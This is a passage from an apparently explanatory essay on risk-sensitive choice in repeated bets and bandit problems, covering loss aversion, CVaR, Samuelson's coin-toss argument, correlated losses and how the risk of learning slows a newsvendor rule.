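| Chance that the risky total is higher | 90% | 60% | 74% | 98% |
| Risky arm: average total in the worst 5% of runs | −8 | −13 | 34 | 800 |
| Steady arm: average total in the worst 5% of runs | −1 | 3 | 67 | 760 |
| Loss weight on the total at which the choice changes | 1.29 | 3.4 | 1,550 | over 10^20 |

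After 1,000 rounds the risky arm is ahead even in its unluckiest runs. The last row applies the loss weight λ to the final total instead of to each payoff. A negative total is so unlikely by then that no sensible weight would make the steady arm the better choice.

A policy that weights the losses in every round adds up the utilities of single bets. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (2023) points out that adding them up is not valid in general, because expected utility theory assigns utilities to the outcomes of a whole decision problem. In its example, a player who faces enough simultaneous bets does best to choose the option with the higher average every time. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, reaches a similar conclusion about risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. If people judge long courses of action as a whole,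 this theory recommends approximately the same choices as ordinary expected utility.

Under mean-variance, the preferred arm changes at ρ = 43.2 over any horizon, because the variance of the total reward grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as the mean does. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* notes that under other risk measures, the arm with the lowest risk in one round may not be the best over many. At α = 0.2, for example, the steady arm has the better CVaR of total reward over horizons up to roughly 300 rounds, and the risky arm has the better CVaR over longer ones.

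### Samuelson's argument about repeated bets

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson questioned whether repetition makes a risk acceptable. He had offered some colleagues at lunch a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused a single toss because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but offered to take 100 tosses. A hundred tosses win $5,000 on average and lose money overall only about once in 2,300 times.

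Samuelson proved that this pair of choices is inconsistent if the colleague maximises expected utility and would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series could lead to. With one toss left, the colleague would refuse it, whatever the earlier results. The next-to-last toss is then effectively the last, so the colleague would refuse that too, and so on back to the first.

By the same reasoning, a player who prefers one steady pull to one risky pull at every possible total should also prefer 1,000 steady pulls to 1,000 risky ones. For example, a player who ranks totals by entropic risk with β = 0.05 values 1,000 risky pulls the same as a guaranteed 743 and 1,000 steady pulls the same as a guaranteed 791. This player prefers the steady pulls even though the risky ones have a 98 per cent chance of giving a higher total.

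Samuelson also objected to the rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave one better off. The rule accepts a bet that wins a million dollars with probability 0.51 and loses a million otherwise, which few people would take. It can also rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. In the table above, the risky arm is more likely to come out ahead over one round than over ten or 100, which is another reason to distrust the rule.

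### Replies to Samuelson

The theorem depends on the player refusing the single bet at every level of wealth, and Samuelson warned in a footnote against applying it beyond that case. If the player would accept a single toss at higher wealth, and losses at lower wealth are not infinitely bad, a long series of tosses may be worth taking.

*Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) reviews the later replies. Tversky and Bar-Hillel, and later Nielsen, gave examples of people who refuse one bet but accept two because their utility has a kink at their current wealth. Loss aversion produces such a kink. If losses are weighted by λ = 2.5, one of Samuelson's tosses has a weighted value of −25. Two tosses have a weighted value of +25, because the possible outcomes are a $400 gain, a $100 gain and a $200 loss, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

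Whelan's own result supports Samuelson. If people become more willing to risk a given sum as they get richer, as economists usually assume, they need more wealth to accept several bets than to accept one. In one of Whelan's calculations, a person needs $401 to accept a single toss and $1,103 to accept 11. But 11 losses would cost $1,100, so the person accepting 11 tosses needs little more than enough to survive the worst case. The result is therefore a weak objection to repeated bets for a player who cannot be ruined.

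Being equally cautious at every level of wealth also has odd consequences. The player with β = 0.05 would refuse a bet with even chances of losing 14 and winning any sum, however large. Few people who expect a total of several hundred would be that cautious. The risk-neutral argument therefore holds for most single owners with a long horizon and secure finances, though the law of large numbers alone does not prove it.

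### When each round falls on a different person

Now suppose that each of the 1,000 rounds affects a different person. Under the risky arm, about 900 people gain 2 and 100 lose 8. Under the steady arm, about 900 gain 1 and 100 lose 1. Choosing the risky arm raises the total by about 200, but it leaves about 100 people 7 worse off each, while the other 900 gain only 1 more each.

If the payoffs are money, the group can share them. Each of the 900 could pay 0.78 to compensate the others and still be 0.22 better off than under the steady arm. Samuelson called this subdividing a risk, as opposed to adding risks. An insurer that covers twice as many ships also doubles its largest possible loss, but spreading the risk over more owners makes each owner's result safer. In the example, 1,000 people who share all the risky payoffs equally each receive 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.095.

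Each patient in a clinical trial gets one pull, so later rounds cannot make up for that patient's bad result. The relevant figures are therefore those for a single round. If patients want protection, the policy has to guard against losses in each round.

It is less clear whose attitude to risk should count. *Taking risks on behalf of another* assumes that reasonable people can differ in how much risk they accept, and discusses whether someone choosing for others may use any reasonable attitude or must defer to theirs. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) describes the same difficulty for designers of self-driving cars and other artificial agents. A designer can look at the combined results of all the agents' choices or take the position of one user, and whenever there is risk, these two views can recommend different choices.

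### When losses do not average out

The 1,000-round calculation assumes that a loss in one round doesn't make a loss in the next more likely. Suppose instead that the risky arm loses 8 in half of its pulls in one run out of five, and never loses in the other four. Across all runs, a pull still has a one-in-ten chance of −8, and the average total is still 1,000. But the total is now 2,000 in four runs out of five and about −3,000 in the other, and adding rounds would increase that loss without making it less likely.

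How much protection is needed here depends on whether the player can react to losses. If the pulls come one after another, the player can leave the risky arm at its first loss, and the average total rises to about 1,760. But no branch can learn from another's losses if 1,000 branches of a firm make the same choice on the same day.

Even weak dependence matters over long horizons. If r is the correlation between any two risky payoffs, the variance of their total is

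9T × (1 + (T − 1) r).

With r = 0.01 and 1,000 rounds, the standard deviation is 315 instead of 95. If the totals are roughly normal, the chance that the risky arm comes out ahead falls from 98 to about 74 per cent, and longer runs barely change it.

Averaging also fails when gains and losses multiply. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) discusses Peters and Gell-Mann's coin toss, which adds 50 per cent to the stake or takes away 40 per cent. The average gain is 5 per cent, but a player who stakes everything each time has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum after one win and one loss. After 50 wins and 50 losses, only half a per cent of the money remains. The bet is attractive if many copies are made side by side with separate stakes. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) criticises a standard textbook for advising readers to repeat any bet with a favourable average, because that advice fails for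 bets like this one.

Which of the two arms is better depends on the size of the stakes relative to the player's wealth. If one unit is 1 per cent of current wealth, the risky arm typically grows that wealth by 0.95 per cent per round and the steady arm by 0.80 per cent. If one unit is 5 per cent, the risky arm typically grows it by 3.5 per cent and the steady arm by 4.0 per cent. The steady arm becomes the better choice when a unit exceeds about 3.8 per cent of wealth, the size at which a loss of 8 units takes away 30 per cent of it. This holds even for a player who does not mind risk and only wants the fastest typical growth.

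### Short horizons and losses that cannot wait

Over ten rounds, the risky arm's worst runs average −13, compared with +3 for the steady arm. A player who chooses the steady arm gives up only 2 units on average. But a policy that has to learn which arm is which may spend all ten rounds finding out.

Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, tested a short bandit problem in which the player divides three units of capital among five arms at each stage. They trained one policy to maximise the average total and a more cautious one that also gave weight to the worse of two sampled outcomes. Over four stages, the cautious policy had a lower standard deviation and sometimes a higher average too. Ruszczyński and Zhang think this is because their model of the problem is crude and caution makes the policy less sensitive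 to the model's errors. Over eight stages, the usual trade-off between average and variability returned, with the cautious policy's average 0.4 per cent lower (12.96 against 13.01) and its standard deviation 2.8 per cent lower.

A long horizon does not help someone who must cover each loss as it comes. A smallholder who lives on their own maize cannot make up for a failed season with a good one three years later, unless they have stored grain or can borrow. A bandit player who can go broke is in a similar position until their budget is large enough to absorb the losses.

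### Steadiness within a run and between runs

A player who wants steady results also has to decide whether the rewards should be steady within a run or the total should be steady across runs. Sani and colleagues, in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, compare two policies on an arm that always pays 0 and an arm that always pays 1. One policy alternates between the arms, and the other picks an arm at random at the start and keeps it for the whole run. The table shows the results over 1,000 rounds, along with results for the same two policies on the risky and steady arms.

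| | Alternate | One arm picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Arms paying 0 and 1: variance within a run | 0.25 | 0 |
| Arms paying 0 and 1: total | always 500 | 0 or 1,000 |
| Risky and steady arms: average variance within a run | 4.69 | 4.68 |
| Risky and steady arms: standard deviation of the total | 68 | 121 |

When the arms pay 0 and 1, the alternating policy's rewards keep changing within a run but its total never varies, whereas the other policy's rewards stay constant and its total depends entirely on one draw. With the risky and steady arms, the two policies have nearly the same variance within a run, although one has a far less predictable total. Sani and colleagues describe the alternating policy's ordinary regret as very small, but when the arms pay 0 and 1, both policies lose half of the available reward on average.

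Vakili and Zhao distinguish the variance of the reward stream from the variance of the final total. They suggest the first for an investor who holds a financial security and may regard its fluctuations over time as the risk, and the second for someone saving for retirement, who may care mostly about the final sum. Exploration risk therefore matters to the investor. For the saver, switching arms on a fixed schedule adds no risk, but choosing which arm to keep based on early luck does.

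### When learning counts as part of the risk

A policy can therefore pick a good option in every run and still be risky, if chance decides which one. In *Beyond Expected Profit*, Besbes and Rieger (2026) work out how much slower learning becomes when this risk counts. They study the newsvendor problem, in which a shop orders stock before it knows demand. The shop has a record of n earlier demands, so there is no exploration. They apply CVaR to the shop's result before anyone sees the record, so a bad outcome can come from a misleading record, low demand or both.

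Suppose the shop earns 9 for each unit sold and loses 1 for each unit left over. Demand is 0 with probability 0.045 and otherwise 1, and the shop judges an order by the average of its worst 5 per cent of results. If it orders nothing, it always earns 0. If it orders one unit, its worst 5 per cent are a loss of 1 with probability 0.045 and a profit of 9 with probability 0.005, which also average 0, so the two orders are equally good by this measure.

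The standard rule places the order that would have done best on the past record. Here it orders nothing if zero demand makes up at least 4.5 per cent of the record, and one unit otherwise. With a long record, each happens about half the time. The overall probability of a loss of 1 is then 0.0225, and the other outcomes in the worst 5 per cent are zeros, so the average over that 5 per cent is −0.0225/0.05 = −0.45. Although every order is optimal, the regret stays near 0.45 however much data the shop collects.

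Besbes and Rieger call this extra amount the sample-risk premium. To counter it, they average the orders suggested by neighbouring values in the sorted record. With a long record, the averaged order here settles near half a unit, which also has a CVaR of 0, and the premium disappears. They prove that the worst-case regret of the best possible rule changes as follows.

| | Average profit | CVaR, including the risk from learning |
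|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1/n^(1/2) | 1/n^(1/4) |
| Data needed to halve it | 4 times as much | 16 times as much |

The rate is slower because the order has to change when the demand distribution changes slightly, but stay nearly the same across records drawn from the same distribution. Records from two similar distributions look much alike, so no rule can do both well.

With the same costs and demand of at most 1, the standard rule's worst-case regret is 5.80 after 100 observations and 1.74 after 10,000. Rules that Besbes and Rieger computed to minimise worst-case regret reduce it to 0.84 and 0.41. Always ordering one unit, regardless of the data, has a worst-case regret of 1, which is also lower than the standard rule's at both sample sizes. On two ordinary demand distributions, however, the computed rule did worse than the standard rule at nearly all sample sizes. A second version,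 with slightly higher worst-case regret than the first, did better than the standard rule in most of the tests.

This kind of protection makes sense when many separate shops or products use the same rule and each bears its own gains and losses. A chain that pools the profits of many shops can average out much of the luck in their individual results, so it has less reason to accept the slower rate.

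### Choosing λ, ρ or α

The player should choose the period over which to measure losses before choosing λ. If gains and losses can offset each other over ten rounds, λ should apply to the ten-round total, and the choice in the example then changes at λ = 3.4. A player who instead applies λ = 2 to every round gives up reward for protection they do not want.

The player's finances sometimes determine the loss weight, λ. If interest and emergency purchases raise the cost of each unit lost to 1.5 units, λ is 1.5. In the example, the steady arm is worthwhile if these extra costs exceed 29 per cent of each loss.

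A player with risk tolerance ρ would give up to 1/ρ units of mean reward to lower the variance by 1. The steady arm lowers the variance by 8.64 and the mean reward by 0.2, which is 0.023 of mean reward per unit of variance. At ρ = 10 the player would give up as much as 0.1 per unit, so the steady arm is the better choice. For CVaR, the player decides what share of the worst outcomes to plan for, such as the worst season in five.

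A wrong setting costs nothing in the long run if it leads to the same arm as the right one. If it leads to the other arm, the loss over 1,000 rounds depends on the player's true loss weight:

| True loss weight | Better arm | Cost of playing the other arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | risky | 200 |
| 1.2 | risky | 60 |
| 1.4 | steady | 80 |
| 2 | steady | 500 |
| 10 | steady | 6,100 |

Small errors in the loss weight λ do little harm when it is near 9/7. Ignoring a strong aversion to losses does far more harm than adding unneeded protection. A player unsure whether the right weight is 1 or 2 should therefore choose the risky arm only if the probability that it is 1 exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Averaging the possible weights gives the same answer because the scores are linear in λ.

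The player must also reset ρ whenever the units of the payoffs change. The CVaR level α does not need resetting, but a wrong choice can still cause losses. If the right level is 0.9 and the player sets 0.5, the policy settles on the steady arm and loses 0.11 of CVaR per round.

People also find it hard to report their own attitude to risk. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report on AI agents that act for users, concludes that actual behaviour is better evidence than hypothetical choices, and that general self-descriptions and track records are more reliable than rankings of lotteries. It suggests that, because such data are coarse, matching users to a few predefined risk classes may work better than estimating a precise setting for each user. In the two-arm example, two classes, one on each side of λ = 9/7, would be enough to choose the final arm.
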